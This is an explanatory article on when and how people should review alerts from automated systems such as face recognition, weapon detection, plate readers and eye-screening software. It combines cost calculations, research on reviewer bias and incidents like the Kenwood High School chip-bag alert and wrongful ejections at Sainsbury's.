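| Reviewer's error rate | Review pays when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 and 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.38 and 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.55 and 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.78 and 0.96 |
| 50% | never |

A less reliable reviewer should therefore see fewer images. Lowering the threshold so that a person looks at everything remotely suspicious, as an owner nervous about the system might, can be expensive. The next table shows this for the invented shop with 10,000 visitors, 20 of them barred. It gives the total cost when a guard checks every alert and staff act only on the ones the guard approves.

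| Threshold | Perfect guard | Guard wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Low (419 alerts) | 439 | 8,477 |
| Middle (68 alerts) | 108 | 1,144 |
| High (19 alerts) | 139 | 267 |
| No camera system | 400 | 400 |

The middle threshold is cheapest with a perfect guard, but the high threshold is cheapest with the fallible one. With the fallible guard, the shop would do better to switch the system off than to use either of the other two settings. At the middle threshold, having the guard check alerts is still cheaper than acting on every alert, which would cost over 10,000, but the owner could also set the system to raise fewer alerts.

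The figures depend on the prices, and a uniform 10% error rate is a simplification. In the face-matching experiments, people made more mistakes on hard pairs, which may be the ones that land in the middle. Better checking can widen the range again. If two people judge separately, each with a 10% error rate, and both must approve before anyone acts, review is worthwhile from about 0.22 to 0.97, even though it costs twice as much.

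The law can also require human review, however high the score. Once the EU's two-person rule applies, a shop it covers won't be able to act automatically on a face match.

### Learning where the person does better

A threshold is based on how sure the model is, not on how likely the reviewer is to be right about the image. Suppose a model is 80% sure about two alerts. One shows a regular customer in daylight, and the guard identifies such images correctly 98% of the time. The other shows a stranger at night, and the guard is right about such images only 60% of the time. It makes sense to pass the daylight image to the guard and leave the night-time one to the model, but a threshold would treat them alike.

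Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, developed a method called learning to defer, which can separate such cases. The training data include a person's answer to each example as well as the correct one. During training, the system is penalised for the model's mistakes on the images it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the images it passes on. It can also be penalised for using the person's time. The system learns to pass on images where this person tends to do better than the model. Because the model is trained together with the part that decides which images to pass on, it can also specialise in the images it keeps.

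Later researchers extended the method to teams. Muric and Minton describe work by Verma and Nalisnick (2022) on sending each case to the most suitable of several experts. A wildlife group could use this to send bat images to one volunteer and badger images to another. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding the best combination of model and deferral rule is computationally hard in general, even for simple linear models, so practical systems usually use a good approximation.

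The method is hard for small operators to use because it needs many examples of a particular person's answers, along with the correct answer for each. A guard who checks ten alerts a day would take months to supply them, and might leave or improve in the meantime. Muric and Minton note that simple confidence thresholds have worked quite well even with complex neural networks. For a shop, two thresholds and a rough estimate of the guard's error rate are probably enough.

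In more recent research, *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which part of a case a person should judge. They had language models rate research papers on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and then worked out which aspects were most worth a human opinion. In their simplest model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is how much people's ratings vary in ways that the software's ratings don't predict, multiplied by how strongly that unexplained variation affects the final result.

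Whether to ask a person therefore depends on more than how much person and machine disagree. If the software always rates clarity two points too high, a formula can subtract two points without anyone's help. But it is worth asking a person about rigour if the software gives almost every paper the same mark while people's marks vary widely, and if rigour affects the outcome.

For 3,408 conference papers, human ratings for three well-chosen aspects predicted the overall score almost as well as ratings for all ten. Choosing the aspects by importance alone, or by the amount of disagreement, worked much worse. A language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, so Tan and colleagues say the results are probably optimistic.

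In a camera system, this approach might mean that the software compares the faces and the guard checks only whether the ban is still in force. The software has no information about that, and the answer can change what staff should do.

### What does 90% sure mean at this site?

All these rules need calibrated confidence, meaning the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Alerts at 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. A face recognition score isn't a probability, so an owner who wants to use the cost formulas must first find out how often matches at each score are correct.

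The owner can check how reliable the scores are by keeping a few hundred results with known outcomes, grouping them by score and counting how many in each group were right. If half the alerts scored around 0.8 were correct, a score of 0.8 means about a 50% chance of being right. Small groups give only a rough estimate. With 20 alerts in a group, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate of 30% or 70%.

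The data should come from the camera's own site, because what a score means depends on the base rate there. Suppose that a supplier tests a weapon detector on pictures half of which show a weapon, and that alerts scoring 0.9 are right nine times in ten, or odds of 9 to 1. At a site where only one picture in 100 shows a weapon, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. With the prices used above, the system should ignore such an alert, whereas at 9 to 1 the owner would have sent it to a fallible reviewer. Fog, a new lens or a different camera angle can also shift the scores, so the owner has to repeat the exercise from time to time.

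*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of object and reports better results on satellite-style images that combine several sensors. A shop could use one threshold for knives and another for guns if its model is overconfident about knives. The owner would need more local data, with enough examples of each object to set its threshold.

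### Mistakes that never reach the reviewer

If a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, a two-threshold system acts on it or discards it without human review. The reviewer's record may still look excellent because it covers only the doubtful cases. To find these mistakes, people also have to check a random sample of the automatic decisions.

Medical screening programmes already do this. In England, a second person rechecks a random 10% of the eye photographs that the first person graded as normal, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). The review suggests rechecking a larger share, at least temporarily, if software takes over the first person's job. In a study of 33,115 photographs, *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*, people regraded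 every photograph that the software marked positive and a random 5% of those it marked negative.

A random sample reveals common mistakes but often misses rare ones. At the middle threshold, the invented shop's system ignores 9,932 visitors, two of whom are barred. Checking a random tenth of them has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. Even if 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. An owner can improve the chance of finding misses by drawing more of the sample from just below the threshold, where they are more likely. Some of the sample still needs to come from the very low scores, because that is where the system's most confident misses are.

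Automatic actions are usually fewer than automatic dismissals, and a wrong action may do more harm than a wrong dismissal. A car park that issues penalty notices automatically might therefore have a person check a fifth of the notices and a far smaller share of the cars it lets through. Police who delete unmatched faces almost at once can't check a sample of them.

### Whose costs count?

In the cost example, a wrong action costs 200, but the innocent customer bears most of that. The shop bears the loss from theft and pays for the guard's time. An owner who considers only the shop's losses might put a wrongful accusation at 10, to cover an apology and some lost business.

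With that price and a perfect reviewer, the owner would have staff act without review on any alert above 0.9. With a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.73, and more than a quarter of the customers flagged at that score would be innocent. The arithmetic is correct in both versions of the example, but the second leaves out most of the harm. Before setting a threshold, an owner should therefore ask how much a mistake harms the person affected. A single average can still hide unfairness if the software wrongly matches some groups more often, because those groups then suffer more of the harm.

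### Eye screening in Singapore and Britain

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Many countries therefore regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. The photographs come from clinics rather than street cameras, but these screening programmes have compared checking by people, by software and by both together more thoroughly than most camera operators have.

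*Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared the actual cost of human grading with the simulated cost of two alternatives, using data on 39,006 patients whom Singapore's programme screened in 2015. In the mixed version, software cleared the patients it classified as healthy and human graders checked the others. In the fully automatic version, the software made every decision. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy figures.

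| | Human | Mixed | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient per year | US$77 | US$62 | US$66 |
| Share of real cases found | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of healthy patients correctly cleared | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.8% |

The mixed version was cheapest and would have saved about a fifth of the annual cost of screening. Full automation needs no graders, but it would wrongly refer 182 of every 1,000 healthy patients, compared with four in the mixed version. These unnecessary specialist appointments probably explain why full automation cost more.

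Human graders in the mixed version see only the patients whom the software flags, so they can't find any case that it misses, and they could wrongly clear some patients it flags correctly. The model gives the mixed version the same share of cases found as the software alone, 89.9%, which assumes that graders never make that mistake. In a later pilot with 1,712 patients in Singapore, the software found 94.7% of the cases that needed referral and human graders found 98.9%. With so few patients, the gap could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that letting software clear people may lead to some missed cases.

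Singapore has moved slowly towards the mixed version. The Ministry of Health's *Efficacy of the SELENA+ system* (2021) reported on 38,215 cases from six public clinics. A preliminary analysis had found the software about as accurate as human graders at detecting sight-threatening damage. At an American diabetes conference in 2025, Colin Tan, a doctor involved in the programme, said people still graded all the photographs. He said only 23% of cases would need a human grader under the mixed version, according to ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening*.

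By August 2026, 23 public clinics were using the software, but people still reviewed its reports. The Lianhe Zaobao newspaper report *RIE项目之一：人工智能眼疾分析系统引入23家综合诊所 每年服务多达20万患者* says the authorities plan to let the system issue reports by itself for patients who don't need a referral. Although 77% of cases would then skip human grading, the authorities expect the workload to fall only by half, perhaps because the remaining cases take longer.

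Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, said in March 2026 that care should be "AI-enhanced, not AI-decided", as CNA's *Singapore to launch AI tool to flag high-risk patients for heart screening* reports. The mixed version of the plan fits awkwardly with that principle, because a person would confirm every referral but software alone would decide that most patients could go home.

Scotland already uses software to filter out healthy eyes before people grade the rest, while England, Wales and Northern Ireland use human graders throughout. The national review found that performance varied widely between products. In the largest study, with 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, three of eight products found as many cases needing referral as human graders did, and the other five found fewer. Those three also flagged more healthy people than human graders, which is a smaller problem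 if a person checks every flagged case.

That study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), concludes that such software could safely select photographs for human grading and might save money. The more cautious national review found no British cost analysis published since 2020 and little evidence on how human graders respond when software sends them more cases. It recommends trying the better products in working clinics. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) opened these findings to public comment until 3 August. The committee still did not recommend automated grading then.

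## What has gone wrong between an alert and an action?

People sometimes act on an alert that reviewers have already rejected, or act against someone the alert didn't concern. Calculations about which alerts to review leave this out because they assume that the reviewer's answer decides what happens next. In several documented cases, people had a chance to check, but an innocent person was still handcuffed, made to leave a shop or jailed. The software was wrong in some of these cases and, according to its suppliers, worked correctly in others.

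### A cancelled gun alert at a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. They had a bag of Doritos with them. The county's schools run their camera footage through Omnilert, gun-detection software, which flagged what Allen was holding. The dispatch time below comes from the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The other times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

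| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched their belongings, but found no gun.

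Two sets of people had checked the alert by then. Omnilert's own monitoring staff first reviewed and approved an image, according to the complaint. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the company told reporters the image closely resembled a gun. The three officials who looked next caught the error, recognising a bag of crisps and cancelling the alert within two minutes.

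But the alert had gone to 15 recipients, five in the school system and ten in the police, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education that The Baltimore Banner reported. Only the school safety office may confirm or cancel an alert, and the rest receive it "for awareness purposes", in the school system's words. A principal who receives a picture of a possible gun can still phone a police officer and set off an armed response, because the safety office's review covers only the official route to the police.

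The cancellation went to the same recipients. The principal had opened the link in the first text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that they had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said officers had cleared the school grounds.

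The warning also became more definite as people passed it on. The principal wrote to the school's police officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica. Yet the first patrol officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description didn't mention the principal's doubt or that three people had already rejected the alert. The students allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

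Seventeen minutes passed between the cancellation and the first officer's arrival, so lack of time doesn't explain any of this. The cancellation wasn't unusual either, since the county's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1% needed a call to the police. Anyone who knew that would have expected a cancellation and looked for one. The alert's 90% confidence rating, which appears in the complaint, may have made one seem unlikely. But unless such high ratings are rare, 90% can't have meant a 90% chance of a gun.

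The lawsuit describes the other 99% of alerts as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That may overstate the error rate a little, since an alert for a real gun on a police officer's belt would also need no police response.

It is unclear how much training the principal had. School officials told investigators that principals had attended in-person sessions before the system went live, but they supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify the claim. According to UA.News, the inspector general found that this principal had received no training. The district says it retrained all its administrators and police partners in November 2025.

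### Who was at fault at Kenwood?

Omnilert said at first that its system had operated as designed, and the superintendent at the time agreed. That fairly describes the software, which is meant to pass on anything that might be a gun. It is a weaker defence of the whole arrangement, because the design also sent the alert to people who weren't supposed to act on it. After the students sued, the company said it was truly sorry for what they had experienced and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but its system couldn't enforce that once someone made a phone call. WMAR-2 News reported that the inspector general similarly found that the school system loses control of an alert when police become involved.

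The students filed their suit on 17 November 2026 against the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. They are seeking damages and an order barring the schools from using the system until the schools have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has ruled on the claims.

One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the principal "overrides the cancellation". Their other representatives write in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* that the principal sent a screenshot without verifying that the alert was still active. School officials say the principal didn't know about the cancellation. If the principal knowingly overrode the safety office, the problem was one person exceeding their authority. But if the principal never saw the cancellation message, another principal with the same phone could easily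 have done the same thing.

Allen is black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it detects moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. That reasoning is weak because software can make more mistakes with some groups even without information about race. Comparing false alert rates across racial groups would provide better evidence. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have contacted police about white students, which the finding doesn't cover.

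### The wrong shopper at Sainsbury's

The police at Kenwood found the person in the picture, but Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, has twice ejected shoppers who, according to its supplier Facewatch, weren't the people its cameras had flagged. Facewatch compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist of people linked to theft or aggression and sends matches to staff devices. Sainsbury's says a trained manager reviews each match before staff act.

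In January 2026, staff at Sainsbury's Elephant and Castle branch in London ordered Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping. Facewatch later confirmed that he had never been on its database. Another person in the shop had triggered the alert, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*.

The second case is harder to reconstruct. On 6 August, Matt Arnold was buying drinks and snacks for a comedy night at the East Dulwich branch. He had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers came over, told him they wouldn't serve him because of an incident earlier that week, and made him leave.

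Facewatch says its alert was correct but was for someone else, whom staff confused with Arnold, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*. Sainsbury's also blames its staff. Arnold says staff told him the AI system had identified him, and that on his way out he saw his face circled in red on an overhead screen.

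The red circle is hard to explain if the system had flagged another man. The screen may circle every face it detects, or someone may have picked Arnold out by hand. The companies were in the best position to find out, since Facewatch keeps cropped pictures of detected faces for up to seven days, according to TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*.

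If the companies are right, the mistake happened at a step that the manager's review didn't cover. The review only checks that the software has matched the right person. Staff then have to find that person in the shop by comparing the picture on a device with the customers in front of them. The software doesn't help with this second comparison, which people find difficult. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people judging pairs of strangers' faces without help were wrong about a quarter of the time.

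Delay also makes misidentification more likely. Alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, and by then the person who triggered one may have left. If so, staff who look for the closest likeness will pick the wrong customer, however carefully they compare.

The managers could also have considered what Arnold was doing. He argued afterwards that a shoplifter doesn't scan a whole trolley of goods and then a loyalty card. He also complained that staff "listen to what the machine tells them to do without thinking". According to the companies, the system hadn't flagged him, but staff could still have trusted an alert so much that they didn't check whom it concerned.

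### What the 99.98% leaves out

After both cases, the companies cited Facewatch's advertised accuracy of 99.98%. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* points out that this figure covers two matching algorithms and a human verification stage, but nothing after the alert reaches a shop worker's device. Mistakes that staff make after that point, such as ejecting the wrong customer, therefore don't lower the figure.

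It's unclear what the other 0.02% means. Facewatch says it is a margin that extra checks filter out before alerts reach staff, not a real misidentification rate, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*. If it were the share of alerts that named the wrong person, the 297,433 alerts that Facewatch sent to British retailers between January and June 2026 would include about 59 errors.

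Earlier in 2026, Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, responded to a Guardian investigation by calling three wrongful challenges "extremely rare" beside more than 500,000 alerts a year, as quoted in Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. This comparison may understate the risk, because the three errors are ones that came to light through a newspaper, while the 500,000 includes alerts after which staff didn't approach anyone. A fairer rate would divide mistaken approaches by all approaches, and shops would have to record both.

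Some of the shoppers in that investigation had a different problem, which was that someone had wrongly linked them to a past incident. The software can then recognise the right face and staff can approach the right customer, even though that customer has done nothing wrong. A manager who compares the two pictures will confirm the match, because both show the same innocent person.

Getting a mistake corrected can be slow. The Greek news site Madata reported that a Sainsbury's manager asked Monia Intze (a transliteration from the Greek), a 58-year-old with terminal cancer, to leave. Security staff had Intze scan a code that led to Facewatch's website, where Intze learned of a lifetime ban for alleged theft. Messages to the company brought only automated replies, and an apology came after Intze wrote to the head of Sainsbury's. Facewatch again said that its system had flagged the right people.

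Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and staff confronted customers because of bad matches. In one case, the chain's mistake led to the search of an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the harm partly to poor photographs and untrained staff, and notes that Rite Aid put the cameras mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

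Sainsbury's switched off the alerts at East Dulwich while it retrained staff, but kept its plan to add the system to about 150 more stores, beyond the 55 or more that already had it. The East Dulwich alerts were back on by October 2026.

### Misread plates in Roseville

Reviewers can check an alert much more easily when the error is visible in the picture. Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety's cameras to look for stolen cars and vehicles linked to felonies. They analysed 1,427 alerts for these vehicles from 2023 and 2024 and found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to the local news site Davis Vanguard. In one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 alerts were wrong.

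One man's car set off at least six false alerts because the software kept reading a 9 on its plate as an 8. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be the cause, but the alerts continued.

Flock blamed Roseville's unusual installation. The city photographs only the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces, and it used older cameras mounted higher and further away than the company recommends. Flock says that in the best conditions its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly. The accuracy for whole plates is lower, because a standard California car plate has seven characters. If each has a 96% chance of being read correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole plate correctly is 0.96^7, or about 75%. Real errors probably cluster on dirty or blurred plates, which would leave more plates entirely correct.

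Most misreads match no list and do no harm, but stolen cars are so rare that the few misreads that match a list can outnumber the genuine hits.

Roseville's police knew of no wrongful stop or arrest resulting from these errors. Their officers must verify every alert before acting, though California doesn't require it, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). An officer can catch a misread by comparing the characters in the photograph with the ones the software reported. This takes seconds and needs none of the skill that face matching does. The officers also had plenty of practice and little reason to trust the software, because they received about two alerts a day and most were wrong.

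The department says it knows of no wrongful stops, but there may have been some, since a driver stopped for two minutes may never complain. The officers' checks also couldn't help when the cameras missed vehicles, including some that police were looking for after mailbox burglaries and a deli break-in.

### Out-of-date lists in Los Angeles

An internal Los Angeles police audit found 161 wrong stolen-car alerts in two months, each followed by a stop of an innocent driver. Police recovered 337 cars over the same period, about two for every mistaken stop. TechSpot reports that a primary cause was outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions.

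Suppose someone steals a car on Monday, police find it on Wednesday, and the owner is driving it to work by Friday, but the police force that took the report has forgotten to remove the car from its list. A camera reads the plate correctly, and an officer checks the photograph. The plate, make, model and colour all match because this is the car on the list. Looking at the picture longer will only make the officer more confident about stopping the driver, who is the victim of the theft.

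To find this error, the officer needs information from another source, such as the force that took the report. Even searching a state database may not help if it contains the same uncorrected entry. The shoppers whom someone had wrongly linked to past incidents were in much the same position, except that a car owner can usually show registration papers, while a shopper can't easily prove that they didn't steal something last month.

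The two cities' figures aren't directly comparable. Roseville counted misread plates, so its analysis may not have shown how many correctly read plates were on a list by mistake. Los Angeles counted stops, so its 161 excludes any wrong alerts that officers rejected before making a stop. But the figures show that a check can work well against one kind of error and not protect against another at all.

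### Arrests after a false face match

Police who search for a face in recorded footage usually have time to look for other evidence, but in several American cases they found none or ignored what they had. The Federation of American Scientists reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches as of March 2026, mostly of black people. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, so nine is a tiny share of such arrests nationally. It is a minimum, though, because the count leaves out anyone whose lawyer never learns that police used the software.

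Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a weak match can turn into an arrest. Police investigating a brutal assault had a grainy picture of someone in a hood, with part of the face hidden. The first mistake was to expect a reliable identification from such a picture. In 2020, a search using it returned Gatlin as a possible match. A possible match is only a reason to look for evidence of whether he was there, but police arrested him without such evidence. He spent 17 months in jail, and clearing his name took two years.

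A detective who compares the two photographs at this point and finds them alike has learned very little. The software chose its candidates because they resemble the picture, so they will look similar whether or not any of them committed the crime. The detective's agreement mostly repeats the software's result, even though it feels like a second piece of evidence.

The same problem affects eyewitnesses. In an invented example, a search produces a suspect who has a 20% chance of being the attacker, and police show a witness his photograph among five others. Suppose the witness would pick him 60% of the time if he were guilty. An innocent suspect who looked no more like the attacker than the other five might get picked 10% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, witnesses would pick 120 guilty suspects (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.6) and 80 innocent ones (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1). A suspect who was picked would therefore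 have a 60% chance of being guilty.

But the software chose this suspect, unlike the other five, for his likeness to the attacker. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, there would be 320 wrong picks instead of 80, and the chance of guilt after a pick would be only 27%. Police who didn't allow for this would think the pick had tripled the strength of their case, when it had added little.

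The Federation of American Scientists notes that in some cases police have also made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's match. If a hint makes the witness equally likely to pick the suspect whether he is guilty or not, the pick leaves the chance that he is guilty at 20%.

Evidence that doesn't depend on likeness is far more useful for checking a face match. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. To catch the error, someone only had to treat the match as a claim that could be wrong and check it against the footage. Police also jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months over bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

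### Four different faults

These cases involve four different faults, and neither checking the alert more closely nor improving the recognition software would have dealt with all of them.

| Fault | Example | Would a closer look at the alert have revealed the error? | Would more accurate recognition have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check can't reveal the error | Out-of-date lists in Los Angeles | No | No |
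| The cancellation doesn't reach the people who act | Kenwood | Reviewers had already found it | Yes |
| Staff approach the wrong person | Sainsbury's, on the companies' account | No, the alert was correct | No |
| Police treat a lead as proof | Gatlin | It should have shown that the picture was too poor | Perhaps, but not reliably with such a picture |

These faults can occur together. If the students' allegations are right, the cancellation at Kenwood was lost and the officers also treated a lead as proof, drawing their guns without looking at the picture they had. With only one of these faults, the students might have been less frightened. Even without the cancellation, a patrol officer who had looked at the picture and doubted it could have walked over and asked what was in the bag.

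Publicly known cases are also a skewed sample because they come from people who complained or sued and from police departments that audited themselves. None involves a reviewer who wrongly cancelled a correct alert. Reviewers presumably make that mistake too, but the shoplifter or car thief who benefits has no reason to report it.

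## How should the human check be designed?

An operator can improve a human check by changing what reviewers see and when, who does the reviewing, and what happens after they answer. Researchers have tested several of these measures in experiments. The case for others, such as making sure a cancellation reaches everyone, rests mainly on incidents like the one at Kenwood High School. Every measure takes time or money, so a small operator will probably have to choose among them.

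### Judging before seeing the software's answer

In one design, the reviewer sees two photographs without a score or verdict and records whether they show the same person before the software's answer appears. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think about a case before they can accept a suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see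 it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

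Overall, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%). Those averages imply that when the AI was right, scores fell from about 72% to about 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing makes people less willing to follow good advice. If the same figures applied to alerts, which is very uncertain, forcing would improve accuracy only where more than about a fifth of alerts were wrong. Participants also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong.

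A later test suggests that people lose much of the benefit of judging first if they can revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was guilty. In one of three cases, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted the statements. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. Once the first group had also seen the assessment, both groups could confirm or change their answers. At that point, 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A larger experiment with 260 people had much the same result.

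Few participants adopted the wrong assessment outright, but nearly half moved to a "medium" probability of guilt, which was counted as an error. In a camera system, such doubt could be useful if answering "not sure" sends the case to someone else.

AI can also influence experts after they have made up their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists made their own estimates and then revised them with an AI's suggestion on screen. The suggestion had nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own estimate (0.44 against 0.55), and more when time was short. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

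It therefore makes sense to lock the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the software to another person. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the AI gives a second opinion and a third party settles disputes.

An alert gives the software's verdict away, so judging first works fully only if the operator mixes in some pairs that the software rejected.

When reviewers are busy, making each check slightly longer can make alerts wait much longer. If one reviewer receives 24 alerts an hour and spends two minutes on each, adding 15 seconds to each check raises the average wait from eight minutes to about 20.

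### What should the screen show?

The reviewer needs the original camera image and the reference picture, both large and unretouched. More than one reference picture helps, since *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) cites an experiment in which people matched strangers more accurately when they could see several images of the same person. Clutter seems to make matching less accurate. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people do worse when a face appears within a realistic identity document. A watchlist entry full of names, dates and warnings might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested that.

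After the reviewer has compared the faces, the screen can show details such as the date of a ban and who last confirmed it. These help the reviewer check whether the list is still right, which is a separate question from whether the faces match.

The similarity score is also best hidden until then. In experiments by Kokje and colleagues, adding a percentage to the software's verdict made people more certain but didn't help them spot its errors. The operator can still use the score to decide which alerts need human review.

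Warnings about conditions known to reduce accuracy should describe the picture under review, for example "face partly hidden" or "reference photo is nine years old". Such conditions affect people as well as software. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) compares two tests of untrained people, who got 90% right with photographs taken in ideal conditions but only 66% when pose, lighting and expression varied. A reviewer can't improve a poor picture, so the warning needs a rule attached, such as not approaching anyone based on a half-hidden face.

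Many products also offer an explanation, such as a coloured map of the parts of the face that influenced the match. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An enlarged number plate beside the characters the software read probably meets that condition, but a coloured map probably doesn't, because the reviewer still has to compare the two faces.

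### Adding a second reviewer

The EU's two-person rule loses some of its value if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer. The more often the second reviewer simply accepts that answer, the more value the rule loses.

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false alerts, a realistic figure for untrained people. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 volunteers viewed pairs of different people whom commercial software had wrongly matched. They judged 8.5% of these pairs to be the same person when the software used the most lenient of three security settings, about 10% at the middle setting and 21% at the strictest. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the people it still confuses look more alike.

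Suppose the first reviewer wrongly confirms 100 of 1,000 false alerts. If a second reviewer judges those 100 without knowing the first answer, and wrongly confirms 10% of them, the same rate as for any other false alerts, ten get through, or 1% of the original 1,000. If the second reviewer sees the first answer and accepts it without checking half the time, 50 get through unchecked and the reviewer wrongly confirms five of the other 50, for a total of 55. If the second reviewer does this nine times in ten, 91 get through, and the second review prevents only nine errors.

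The table also shows what happens to correct alerts if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Arrangement | False alerts confirmed | Correct alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two who judge separately and must both confirm | 1% | 19% |
| Two, where the second goes along half the time | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, where the second goes along nine times in ten | 9.1% | 10.9% |
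| Two who judge separately, with a third to settle disagreements | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two confirmations nearly doubles the number of correct alerts that the operator loses. The loss could be much larger with reviewers like Edakoth's volunteers, who failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. Two such reviewers judging separately would reject more than half. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers chose the genuine pairs that the software had scored lowest. A third reviewer greatly reduces the loss and reviews only 18% of alerts.

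Reviewers' mistakes aren't fully independent even when they work separately, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 2% of the easier half of false alerts and 18% of the harder half. Each still confirms 10% overall, but both confirm 1.6%, instead of the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent. In the extreme case, where one false alert in ten fools everybody and the rest fool nobody, the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed.

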